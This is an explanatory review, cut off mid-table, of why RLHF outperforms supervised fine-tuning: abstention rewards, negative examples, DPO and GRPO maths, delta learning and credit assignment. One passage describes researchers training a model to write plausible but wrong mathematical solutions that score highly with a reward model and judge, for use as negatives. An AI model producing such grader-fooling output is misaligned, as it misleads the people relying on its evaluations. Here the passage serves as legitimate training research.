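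Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p, the model's probability of being right, is greater than (abstain − wrong) / (right − wrong), where each term is the reward for that outcome. If abstaining and being wrong earn the same reward, the threshold is zero, so guessing is worthwhile whenever the model has any chance of being right.

Reinforcement learning can't reinforce "I don't know" if the policy never produces that answer. Goldberg therefore suggests starting with some SFT on examples of abstaining. Schulman divided the work similarly, with SFT teaching the model how to express doubt or challenge a premise and reinforcement learning teaching it when to.

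### Training on unfamiliar facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, with short factual questions such as where a place is. They sampled 170 answers to each question from the pretrained model, using ten prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

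The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Stopping when accuracy on held-out questions peaked avoided most of the harm, because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then. Training until it had learned every example did considerable damage. With only unknown facts in the data, accuracy fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8%. On questions that the pretrained model had consistently answered correctly, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Across all the datasets, test accuracy in percent roughly followed

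accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (share of data that is known and learned) − 8.3 · (share that is unknown and learned)

Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on question types absent from the training data, though by less. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general tendency to answer without grounds. They tested only one model.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) hypothesised in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model answers unfamiliar questions with the kinds of answers paired with unfamiliar examples in its training data, since making the same blind guess for all of those examples lowers the loss. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, and in one version the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards half B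 and half C.

They also fine-tuned the model on trivia questions, labeling the unfamiliar ones "I don't know". The model then gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels regardless of familiarity, the model abstained at the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Examples of abstaining therefore help only if they match the gaps in the model's knowledge, which the person writing the examples can't see.

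### Forgetting or guessing

The drop in accuracy that Gekhman and colleagues found may have another cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer open models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. It stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts.

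They then taught a model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. With a million facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the identifiers by at most 4. Names with one or two parts replaced by random characters did intermediate damage. If learning to answer without knowledge caused the damage, realistic names and identifiers should have been equally harmful. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mostly overwrite old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

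This weakens Gekhman and colleagues' results as evidence for Schulman's argument but doesn't refute the argument. Kaplan and colleagues count a hallucination only when the model gets wrong a question it used to get right, whereas Schulman was mainly concerned with questions the model never could answer. A model could keep all its old knowledge and still make up answers about everything else. It might also learn to make up answers only about places with strange identifiers, which a test on real ones would not detect.

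Feedback training may also cause less forgetting, since a policy's own samples seldom contain facts that are new to it. The KL penalty may help too. Kaplan and colleagues reduced forgetting from about 15 points to 2 by penalising the model for moving away from the next-token probabilities of an earlier copy of itself, and they note that this resembles the penalty in RLHF. Plain SFT on 15,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset lowered the model's factual accuracy by 2.6 points. With the penalty, accuracy rose by 3.1 points, and the AlpacaEval score was slightly better than with plain SFT. Some of RLHF's advantage on facts could therefore come from staying close to the starting model rather than from the reward.

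### Rewards that leave room for "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning encourages a model to abstain only if the reward favors abstaining. Kang and colleagues trained policies with PPO, giving +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also earned −3, the policies guessed more often as questions became less familiar. When abstaining earned 0, which makes answering worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 60%, they abstained more often as questions became less familiar.

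Many later systems train on a reward that depends only on whether the answer is right. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that such a reward quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, whereas a three-level reward kept it at a meaningful level. Its algorithm samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention, a two-level reward gives both −1, so the policy learns no preference between them.

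Three-level rewards can cause the opposite failure. *KARL* (2026) describes policies that collapsed into abstaining too often under fixed rewards of +1 for correct answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for wrong answers. The algorithm divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of scores in the group. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, which is common on hard questions early in training, this division cancels the size of the gap between their scores. Abstaining then gets the same push whether it scores 0 or −0.9, so the threshold calculation no longer describes what the policy learns. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, all the scores are equal and learning stops.

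For long answers, a policy needs a score that reflects how many of its claims are true. Kang and colleagues gave biographies and plot summaries +2 for each correct fact and −3 for each incorrect one, and used an automatic fact-checker to train the reward models. One reward model learned from answers written by GPT-3.5, and the other from answers written by the Llama model they were training.

| Average share of facts that were true | SFT | RL, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | RL, reward model trained on Llama's own answers |
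|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Plot summaries | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

The GPT-3.5 answers contained true facts that the reward model could not verify, and labelling them as correct trained it to give high scores to unfamiliar claims. Schulman's problem can therefore affect reward models too. The comparison with SFT is less controlled, because the SFT model trained on reference texts that nobody had adjusted to its knowledge and received none of the fact-checker's verdicts.

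*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that a reward penalising any incorrect content reduced hallucination in two Qwen3 models more than the other rewards tested. Optimising for a general language-model judge raised the hallucination rate in long answers to 65.4%.

### Matching demonstrations to the model

Developers can also fix the demonstrations. Gekhman and colleagues found that removing unknown facts from the data prevented most of the damage from long training. Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" also led the model to decline some questions. With half the data unknown, ordinary SFT with early stopping answered every question and got 43.0% right. The model trained on relabelled data answered 58.7% of questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 57% wrong before. Under the +1, 0,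 −2 reward, that improves the score per 100 questions from −71 to about −9. Never answering would score 0, so even this model answered too often for such a severe penalty.

For longer answers, *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares several ways of rewriting demonstrations to fit what the model knows. All but one produced a higher share of supported claims than standard SFT. The method with the highest share made fewer supported claims in total and refused much more often. Most refusals concerned subjects on which standard SFT had hallucinated, but on one of the two test sets the model also refused questions about well-known subjects. The score counts a refusal as fully supported, which raises the scores of models that refuse often.

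These results partly contradict Goldberg's claim that pure SFT isn't enough. To relabel the data, a developer has to sample and check the model's answers, which provides the same information that reinforcement learning uses. The labels also go out of date when the model changes. The advantage here comes from checking the model's own answers, and either training method can use the results. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) goes further by training for accuracy alone and then using an estimate of the model's confidence to decide which answers to withhold.

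### What raters have to be able to do

Unlike the usual explanation of RLHF, this one applies even when people write good demonstrations. A better-informed writer may even do more harm by including more facts that the model lacks. Gekhman and colleagues cite a study by Lin and colleagues that fits this. A model fine-tuned on answers that another version had written using retrieved documents was less factual than one fine-tuned on answers written without them.

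Raters do need to be able to check facts, however. Suppose that they catch a wrong answer with probability c and otherwise score it as right. The expected score for answering becomes 1 − 3c(1 − p), so answering pays when

p > 1 − 1/(3c)

The threshold for answering is 67% confidence if raters catch every error and 33% if they catch half. If they catch a third or fewer, the policy does better to answer however little it knows. Unaided labellers in Saunders and colleagues' experiment found 27% of planted flaws, which is below a third, although those flaws were meant to be hard to spot. If raters also prefer confident answers, the threshold falls further. Schulman acknowledged in his talk that RLHF relies on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right".

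Schulman's solution is also hard to apply with comparisons, because it depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention. He noted that a reward model trained on rankings measures this poorly. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gaps in the example correspond to raters preferring a right answer to "I don't know" 73% of the time, and "I don't know" to a wrong answer 88% of the time. If raters always ranked the three in that order, their rankings would not show how large the gaps are.

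A reader commenting on Goldberg's page objects that in InstructGPT's results, the supervised models hallucinated less than the RLHF ones. Another reader replies that this held only for the largest model. Those results are counts of invented details in tasks such as summarisation, where the prompt supplies the facts, so they don't test an argument about answering from memory. The argument also can't explain why feedback training won on Reddit summaries, because the post contained everything the model needed.

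## Learning from bad answers as well as good ones

Goldberg has another argument for reinforcement learning, which doesn't depend on the model's knowledge. Every demonstration is an answer that somebody approved of, so a model trained by imitation gets no examples of answers marked wrong. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and gets feedback on each one, including the wrong ones.

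Goldberg argues that, in learning theory, being able to ask whether an answer is right makes a large difference. A learner who sees only correct examples depends entirely on which ones the teacher chooses. If the teacher leaves out the important cases, through malice or carelessness, the learner can settle on a false rule and never see anything that contradicts it. A learner who can propose answers and have them checked can test the false rule directly, and even an unhelpful teacher then has to reveal the mistake.

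Suppose every demonstration of a medical answer ends with advice to see a doctor. The learner can't tell whether that advice is required or just common, but one trial answer without it, marked right or wrong, would help it find out. This argument only concerns what a learner could learn by trying the right answers. A policy gets feedback only on the answers it samples, so it doesn't test answers it would never write.

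### How a bad answer enters the loss

SFT already lowers the probability of some answers, because probabilities have to add up to one. Suppose a policy gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, with one adjustable number for each answer. One step of SFT on a demonstration of A raises A's number by 0.5 times the learning rate, and lowers B's by 0.3 times the learning rate and C's by 0.2 times. It lowers B's number more than C's only because B was more likely, even if B is the better answer.

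A step that treats B as a negative example lowers B's logit by 0.7 times the learning rate and raises A's and C's by 0.5 and 0.2 times the learning rate. Most of the probability B loses goes to A, which the policy already favoured. The negative example marks B as bad but gives no information about whether A is better than C.

DPO uses a good and a bad answer together. Differentiating its loss shows that each step moves the policy's parameters in the direction

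β · (1 − P) · [∇ log π(winner) − ∇ log π(loser)]

where ∇ log π(y) is the change in parameters that raises the probability of answer y fastest, and P is the probability that the policy's scores currently give to the recorded choice. The winner and loser get equal and opposite weights. These weights shrink as the policy comes to agree with the choice, from 0.5 when P is 50% to 0.05 when P is 95%. Only the difference matters to the loss, so both answers can become less likely as long as the loser's probability falls faster.

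Reinforcement learning methods such as PPO build on the policy gradient, which is

average over the policy's samples of (r − b) · ∇ log π(y)

Here r is the answer's reward and b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward for that prompt. Answers that score below the baseline therefore become negative examples. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for tasks with checkable answers, uses the average reward of a group of sampled answers as the baseline and divides r − b by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the weights depend only on how many answers in the group are correct.

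| Share of the group that is correct | Weight on each correct answer | Weight on each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +3.00 | −0.33 |
| 50% | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 90% | +0.33 | −3.00 |

Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update, because ∇ log π(y) averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Without a baseline, wrong answers have a weight of zero and training uses only the correct ones, but on fresh samples the average update is the same. Discarding wrong answers therefore already uses the information that they are wrong, so Goldberg's argument supports letting a policy test its own answers more than it supports lowering the probability of wrong ones.

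The baseline does change how noisy the updates are. Updates randomly make features of an answer's wording more or less likely, even when those features have nothing to do with correctness. If an answer is correct with probability p, the variance of this random push is proportional to p without a baseline and to p(1 − p) with one. The baseline therefore cuts the variance by 90% for a policy that is right 90% of the time, but by only 10% for one that is right 10% of the time.

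Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured how the effects of the positive and negative halves of a loss change during training. They collected the finished policy's answers to held-out prompts, then checked at earlier checkpoints whether each half was moving the policy towards those answers. In DPO on prompts unlike the training data, the positive half did so early in training and the negative half did so later. Removing the negative half early or the positive half later lowered the win rate, so each half was useful even while it pushed the policy away from its final answers.

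In PPO and GRPO, the negative half consistently pushed away from the finished policy's answers. The researchers interpret this as keeping the policy exploring. But the same pattern could appear without any useful exploration, because raising the probability of almost any of a policy's own samples moves the policy towards its typical answers, and lowering that probability moves the policy away from them.

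### Weak answers over weaker ones

Negative examples have a bigger effect when the preferred answers aren't very good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained Llama models on answers from weaker models. They started from UltraFeedback and removed every answer from a model that ranked near or above the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on Chatbot Arena. They then trained with either DPO on the remaining pairs or SFT on the preferred answers alone, and averaged the scores over eight benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills.

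| Model | Before | SFT on the preferred answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT on the preferred answers brought both models closer to the weaker models that had written those answers. DPO used the same preferred answers but improved both models slightly. Geng and colleagues conclude that the difference in quality between two answers (the "delta") can improve a model even when its own answers are already better than both.

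In one experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 50,000 prompts, and each answer was paired with one from the 3-billion-parameter model, so that no preferred answer would be better than the larger model's own. DPO with the larger model's answers as the preferred ones raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on the same answers lowered it to 62.7. DPO with the pairs reversed, so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, lowered it to 63.2.

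Gains of 0.4 and 0.6 points are small enough to be due to chance, but a larger experiment produced a bigger effect. Tülu 3 is an open recipe for training assistants. It produces comparisons by having GPT-4o score answers from strong models, which costs about $10,000. Geng and colleagues took the recipe's 8-billion-parameter SFT model and replaced those comparisons with pairs from two small Qwen models, always preferring the larger one's answer without having a judge look at either.

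| Comparisons used for DPO | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 comparisons | 63.0 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 45.8 on these benchmarks, far below the policy that learned from its answers. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 57.5, about the same as the policy. Preferring the larger model's answer is a crude rule, but it agreed with GPT-4o's choice 80.5% of the time for the best of these datasets.

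### Why the order matters more than the writer

Two answers from similar models share many faults. DPO raises the probability of one answer and lowers that of the other, so the shared faults largely cancel out and the policy learns mainly from the differences between them. SFT trains only on the better answer, so the policy learns its faults too.

Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple classifier that labels points 0 or 1 according to which side of a plane they lie on. Each classifier has a direction, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one. Let α be the cosine of that angle. Training moves a student towards one teacher's direction and away from a weaker teacher's, and the difference between the two has a component of

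α(better teacher) − α(weaker teacher)

along the true direction. This is positive whenever the order is correct, however bad both teachers are. Teachers with α of 0.3 and 0.1 label only 60% and 53% of points correctly, but learning from the difference between them can improve a student with α of 0.8, which is right about 80% of the time.

The proof assumes that the teachers' errors don't reinforce the student's own. Random errors in many dimensions rarely reinforce each other, but models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes. Training also has to stop before the student picks up the teachers' errors along with the useful signal.

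The size of the difference between the preferred and rejected answers also matters. Geng and colleagues made 21 sets of comparisons, one for each pair of seven Qwen models, and had GPT-4o rate samples of the answers from 1 to 5. The policy improved more as the gap in average rating grew, up to about 0.55, and then levelled off. Preferring the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the policy worse. In those cases, training made both the preferred and rejected answers less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that both were much better than the policy's own answers, so training discouraged good behaviour.

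SFT, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from models stronger than the policy. SFT on the 72-billion-parameter model's answers improved the policy less than DPO did on the best pairs whose winning answers came from a 3-billion-parameter model. But the starting policy had already gone through SFT on strong answers, so it may have had little to gain from more.

### When the policy overshoots

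A pair of answers shows which way a model should change but not how far. Geng and colleagues demonstrated this with the number of bold headings in an answer. Before training, their 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 per answer.

| Training | Average number of headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
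| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

The policy trained to prefer three headings to two turned nearly every word into a heading. The reversed and equal pairs show that DPO does not add headings regardless of the data. Geng and colleagues count the result as support for their hypothesis because they had defined quality as the number of headings, but no reader would want such an answer.

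The DPO loss explains part of this. If every pair favours more headings, the policy can always lower the loss by widening the gap between the two answers' scores. If only three in four pairs favoured more headings, the loss would be lowest when the policy gave that choice a 75% probability, and widening the gap further would raise it. Even then, the pairs contain no answer with 80 headings, so nothing in the data directly discourages one.

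Real preferences have the same weakness whenever they mostly point one way within the range of answers people have compared. For example, a mild preference for longer answers among ordinary ones is weak evidence of how people would judge very long ones. New comparisons of the policy's current answers would expose the problem, because a person who saw an answer with 81 headings would probably choose the other one. So a policy can learn to write better than weak writers without examples from strong ones, but developers need a way to tell when it has taken a preference too far.

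### Right and wrong answers that a program can mark

On mathematics problems, a program can mark the policy's own answers, so researchers can test what the wrong ones add without relying on anyone's taste. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, compared training on correct answers alone with training on correct and wrong answers together. Their method, negative-aware fine-tuning, starts from the fact that a policy's answers to a question are a mixture:

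π_old = p · π₊ + (1 − p) · π₋

Here p is the share of the old policy's answers that are correct, and π₊ and π₋ are the distributions of correct and wrong answers. The old policy is a mixture of the two, so any model of π₊ implies a model of π₋, which is (π_old − p · π₊) / (1 − p). The method fits π₊ to the correct answers and the implied π₋ to the wrong ones, both with the usual SFT loss. Suppose p is 0.4 and the old policy gives some wrong answer a probability of 0.3. As the new policy's probability for that answer falls from 0.3 to 0, its probability under the implied π₋ rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Fitting the wrong answers therefore lowers their probability under the new policy, without an explicit reward.

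The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is a refinement of GRPO.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Correct answers only | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| Correct and wrong answers (NFT) | 51.7 | 59.2 |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |

All the methods used the same questions and general settings, and sampled fresh answers as the policy changed. Training on correct answers alone produced about four fifths of the gain on both models, and adding the wrong ones closed most or all of the remaining gap to reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues also prove that, with fresh samples, their method and GRPO make the same updates if each question gets a suitable weight. Penalizing wrong answers as strongly as the loss allowed made the results worse, so they limited the penalty.

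Training on wrong answers also affected how varied the outputs were. Policies trained only on correct answers became steadily more certain of each next token, while those trained on both kinds became less certain. This fits the noise argument, since reinforcing only correct answers also reinforces whatever wording they happened to use.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, added the missing test of training on wrong answers alone. They used DAPO with a Qwen and a Llama model of about the same size, and updated the policy on either only the correct answers or only the wrong ones. SynLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

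| Model and test | Before | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 71.0 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 35.7 | 36.9 | 38.6 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 24.8 | 1.5 | 42.6 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 |

Wrong answers were nearly as useful as correct ones in mathematics and useless on their own in the logic puzzles. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how familiar the model already is with the task. The policy gradient gives a more exact reason. Since ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's samples, its average over wrong answers points in exactly the opposite direction to its average over correct ones and is p / (1 − p) times as large, where p is the policy's success rate. A wrong answer from a policy that succeeds 40% of the time therefore carries about two thirds as much signal as a correct one. At a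 1.5% success rate, it carries about a sixty-sixth as much, and random noise can easily obscure a signal that small.

The same ratio may explain why wrong answers achieved nothing alone but raised Qwen's score on the puzzles from 24.8 to 42.6 when added to the correct ones. Once the correct answers had raised the success rate, Qwen could learn more from the wrong ones.

The mathematics result for Qwen calls for some caution, because training with random rewards raised the model's MATH-500 score from 40.8 to 57.5, more than half the gain from accurate rewards. Qwen could also complete 40% of the MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 80% of their text, which suggests that it had seen them before. Much of the improvement therefore came from bringing out what the model could already do, and many kinds of training would have done the same.

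Training on one kind of answer can also break a policy. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) ran the same comparison on three models. Training on either kind alone improved a mathematics model, though less than training on both. It damaged a second model, which had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one. The third, a general pretrained Qwen3 model, learned to guess answers without working them out when it trained only on correct answers. When it trained only on wrong ones, its reward rose and fell without lasting progress and it eventually wrote garbled text, because each update moved probability from likely tokens to others, whether or not those were better.

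### A penalty that needs no judge

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, found that a policy can gain from negative examples that nobody has judged. They began with on-policy distillation, using a version that gives each token the student writes the weight

log(teacher's probability for the token / student's probability for the token)

A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student learned mathematics from a 4-billion-parameter teacher whose signals were often misleading. On the tokens that stated the final answer, 20% of correct responses got a negative weight and 41% of incorrect ones got a positive weight. Training only on responses with misleading signals worked about as well as training on all the responses or only the others.

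Ding and Zhang then removed the teacher. They took the 20% of tokens to which the student had assigned the lowest probability when it wrote them and gave each a weight of −0.5. The student's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, rose about as much as it had with the teacher. When the same tokens had a fixed weight of 0.2 instead, the student's answers shrank to almost nothing and then turned to gibberish.

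A fixed penalty on every sampled token would have no effect on average, so the signal must come from singling out unlikely tokens. These tokens are often mistakes introduced by random sampling. Lowering their probability makes the policy choose the tokens it already rates as more probable more often, much as an imitator can beat its demonstrators by always giving the most probable answer.

Making the penalty larger where the model was less certain raised accuracy further, to 48.9% over 32 attempts per problem, compared with 32.1% for distillation and 13.4% before training. But the model's optional reasoning mode was switched off, and the untrained model scored 46.6% with it on. The model's answers also grew to about 12,000 tokens in the fixed-penalty experiment. The penalty may have revived an existing habit of long reasoning, and a model without that habit might gain much less. The result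 also makes distillation a less reliable guide to the value of a teacher's judgement, since some of distillation's benefit may come from penalties that would work without a teacher.

### Treating the policy's own samples as the bad answers

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) also makes negative examples without a judge. It pairs each demonstration with the policy's own answer to the same prompt and trains on the pairs with a DPO-like loss, always counting the demonstration as the winner. The updated policy then generates the losing answers for the next round. If negative examples were valuable in themselves, SPIN would provide the benefit of feedback training from demonstrations alone.

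Swamy and colleagues prove that when the loss is a linear function of the difference between the two answers' scores, SPIN is equivalent to SFT in expectation. The update is then proportional to

∇ log π(demonstration) − ∇ log π(own sample)

and the second term averages to zero, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change the policy gradient. What remains is the SFT update with some added noise. A sample that training pushes down only because the policy wrote it contains no information about whether it was bad.

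The usual loss is nonlinear, but this makes no difference at the start of each round, when the policy being trained is identical to the one that generated the samples. Every pair then has the same weight, so the average step is again an SFT step. Any advantage has to come later in the round, when pairs that the policy already separates well get less weight and the samples come from an earlier version of the policy. These changes may help, for example by concentrating training on demonstrations that the policy still gets wrong, but they add no new judgements about answers.

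SPIN also depends on the demonstrations being better than the policy's answers. Geng and colleagues came close to testing the opposite case with reversed pairs, from which the policy learned to prefer a weaker model's answers to its own, and its average score fell. A policy trained with SPIN can therefore do no better than its demonstrators, whereas one trained with DPO on correctly ordered pairs of weak answers can surpass the writers of both answers.

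### What a negative example has to carry

A negative example needs to be worse than its alternative in a way the policy can learn from. Di, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* by changing which wrong answers DPO used. They trained a model to write mathematical solutions that look sound but reach the wrong answer, rewarding it for wrong answers, proper formatting, and high scores from a reward model and a judge. In one example, the reward model gave the deceptive solution 3.34, a correct solution 3.21 and an ordinary wrong one −3.13.

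They paired these deceptive solutions with correct answers from policies already trained with reinforcement learning, then trained those policies further with DPO. Of the kinds of negative example they tried, only the deceptive ones improved all three policies' average scores on seven benchmarks. The gain for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 2.03%. An ordinary wrong answer may have a different layout from a correct one or contain an obvious blunder, so the policy can learn to tell them apart without checking the reasoning.

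The result may be confounded, because the policy wrote the winning answers and a different model wrote the losing ones. DPO could have learned to avoid the other model's style as well as its errors, though it is hard to see why avoiding a style would improve the mathematics.

The experiments are consistent with each other if negative examples help by isolating a fault. Two answers that differ in many unimportant ways teach the policy mostly about those differences, and a pair ranked in the wrong order teaches it the fault. The fault should also be one the policy commits fairly often, since lowering the probability of an answer it would never write changes little. The policy also needs a better answer to write instead, because training on the wrong answer alone shifts probability to whatever other answers the policy already favors. On SynLogic the policy almost never had a better answer available,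 so wrong answers helped only when correct ones were included.

RLHF tends to meet these conditions because the policy writes both the high-scoring and the low-scoring answers, and the reward model ranks them. But if the reward model misses a fault, pushing down the low-scoring answers does nothing to remove it, and if the reward model prefers answers with the fault, training makes the fault more common.

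## Scoring whole answers instead of single tokens

A reward model gives an answer one score, while the SFT loss adds up a term for every token. The idea that RLHF gains from scoring whole answers combines two claims. The first is that a score for the whole answer measures what people want, while the probability of each next token does not. The second is that reinforcement learning is better than imitation at credit assignment, which means working out which tokens made an answer good or bad. The two claims need separate evidence, because a method can have the right objective and still be poor at identifying which tokens to change.

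### Supervised fine-tuning as a weighted policy gradient

Written out token by token, the policy-gradient update for one answer is

(r − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

SFT on a demonstration uses the same sum with a weight of 1 in place of r − b, the reward minus the baseline. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats SFT as the special case in which every answer has a reward of 1 and comes from a fixed source. A weight of 1 on the policy's own samples would leave the policy unchanged on average, so everything the policy learns from SFT comes from the choice of demonstrations.

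In this formula, the weight is outside the sum, so all tokens in an answer share one weight under both methods. Reinforcement learning changes how much the whole answer counts and can make the weight negative.

Engineers could also put whole-answer scores into SFT by weighting the demonstrations. If ratings average 6 out of 10, a demonstration rated 9 would get a weight of +3 and one rated 3 would get −3. Negative weights are risky on a fixed dataset because training keeps seeing the same bad answer and can lower its log-probability without limit. In reinforcement learning, the policy stops sampling a bad answer once it becomes unlikely, so training stops pushing it down. When Le Roux and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with negative weights on a fixed dataset, its accuracy on school mathematics fell substantially. Their remedy shrinks the weight on a bad answer as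 the policy becomes less likely to write it.

Although the SFT loss scores single tokens, a policy that matched its demonstrators exactly would get whole answers right as often as they do. When the policy can't match them exactly, the loss determines which errors remain.

### One word in fifty

Suppose two answers about a drug are each 50 tokens long and differ only at the twentieth token. One correctly says that the drug "is not approved for children", and the other says that it "is now approved for children".

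If the policy gives each of the correct answer's 50 tokens a probability of 0.5, the total SFT loss is 34.7, and "not" contributes one-fiftieth of it. Raising the probability of "not" from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.68. Raising the probability of each of the other 49 tokens from 0.500 to 0.507 lowers it by the same amount, although a reader would hardly notice the difference.

DPO compares the summed log-probabilities of the two answers. Both answers have the same first 19 tokens after the same text, so those terms cancel. At the twentieth token, where the answers differ, the first DPO step with β = 1 raises "not" and lowers "now" by exactly as much as an SFT step would. Unlike SFT, DPO doesn't train on the 19 shared tokens.

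The 30 tokens after the decisive word don't cancel, because they follow different text in each answer. DPO raises their probability after "not" and lowers it after "now", so part of the training goes into how to continue a sentence that is already wrong. The cancellation also depends on the two answers sharing an opening. Answers sampled separately usually diverge within a few words, which spreads the signal over nearly all their tokens.

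Reinforcement learning has no matched pair, so it has to find the decisive word by averaging over many samples. Suppose each of the other 49 positions is a free choice between two equally good synonyms, the policy starts at 50% everywhere, and each position has its own parameters. Answers with "not" get a weight of +1 and answers with "now" get −1. Every sample pushes the twentieth position towards "not" by the same amount, and pushes each other position by that amount in a random direction. The push on the decisive word grows in proportion to n, the number of samples, while the random pushes grow only in proportion to √n. After 49 samples, the push on the decisive word equals the combined random push on all the others, and after 4,900 it is ten times as large.

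SFT gives exactly the same figures at the start of training if the demonstrations always use "not" and their other words are chosen freely. So in this example, reinforcement learning is no better than imitation at finding the word that matters.

PPO can do better by training a value model that estimates, after each token, what score the finished answer will get. If the estimate drops when the policy writes "now", PPO can put more of the blame on that token. But the value model also learns from whole-answer scores, so it learns which word was decisive by the same kind of averaging. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit.

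One objection to the credit-assignment claim is that a demonstration labels each of the fifty positions with the word a person wrote there, while a reward gives one number for all fifty. If whole-answer scores are therefore a poorer signal about individual tokens, any gain from them must come from the objective, despite worse credit assignment. The objection is right that demonstrations provide more supervision, but 49 of the 50 labels in the example are for words that make no difference to the reader.

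### Sequence-level training in translation

Researchers in machine translation tested the claim about the objective years before RLHF was common. In *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) began with a model trained in the ordinary way on pairs of sentences. For each source sentence, they sampled up to 100 translations and shifted probability towards those with a better BLEU score, which measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with reference translations. The model had already trained on these references, so the method used no new human data.

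BLEU rose by up to 7.2 points on Chinese–English, from 33.7 to 40.9 on one test set, and by about 1.5 points on English–French and English–German. Two people compared 100 pairs of translations without knowing which model had produced which. They preferred the retrained model's translation about 54% of the time and the ordinary model's about 23%. In one example, the ordinary model translated a sentence about a delegation fluently but used "chinese" twice and left out two Senate assistants. The retrained model included the assistants.

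Training on TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, improved TER but lowered another measure, NIST, from 8.3 to 6.0. Whole-answer training improves whatever the score measures, so it helps people only as far as the score matches what they want.

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, doubted that the reward caused such gains. Reinforcement learning with a BLEU-based reward raised their system's score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they replaced the reward with a constant 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72. They suspected that training mostly made the policy's probabilities more peaked. A policy usually samples words that are already likely, so rewarding whatever it samples tends to make those words even more likely. In their simulations, reinforcement learning reliably made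 the best word the most probable only if it had started as the second most probable.

In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) found that the gains from policy-gradient training depended on how much the model had left to learn. No policy-gradient method gained much on the kind of text the model had trained on. They then took a model trained on one collection of translations and adapted it to another.

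| Training on the new collection | BLEU |
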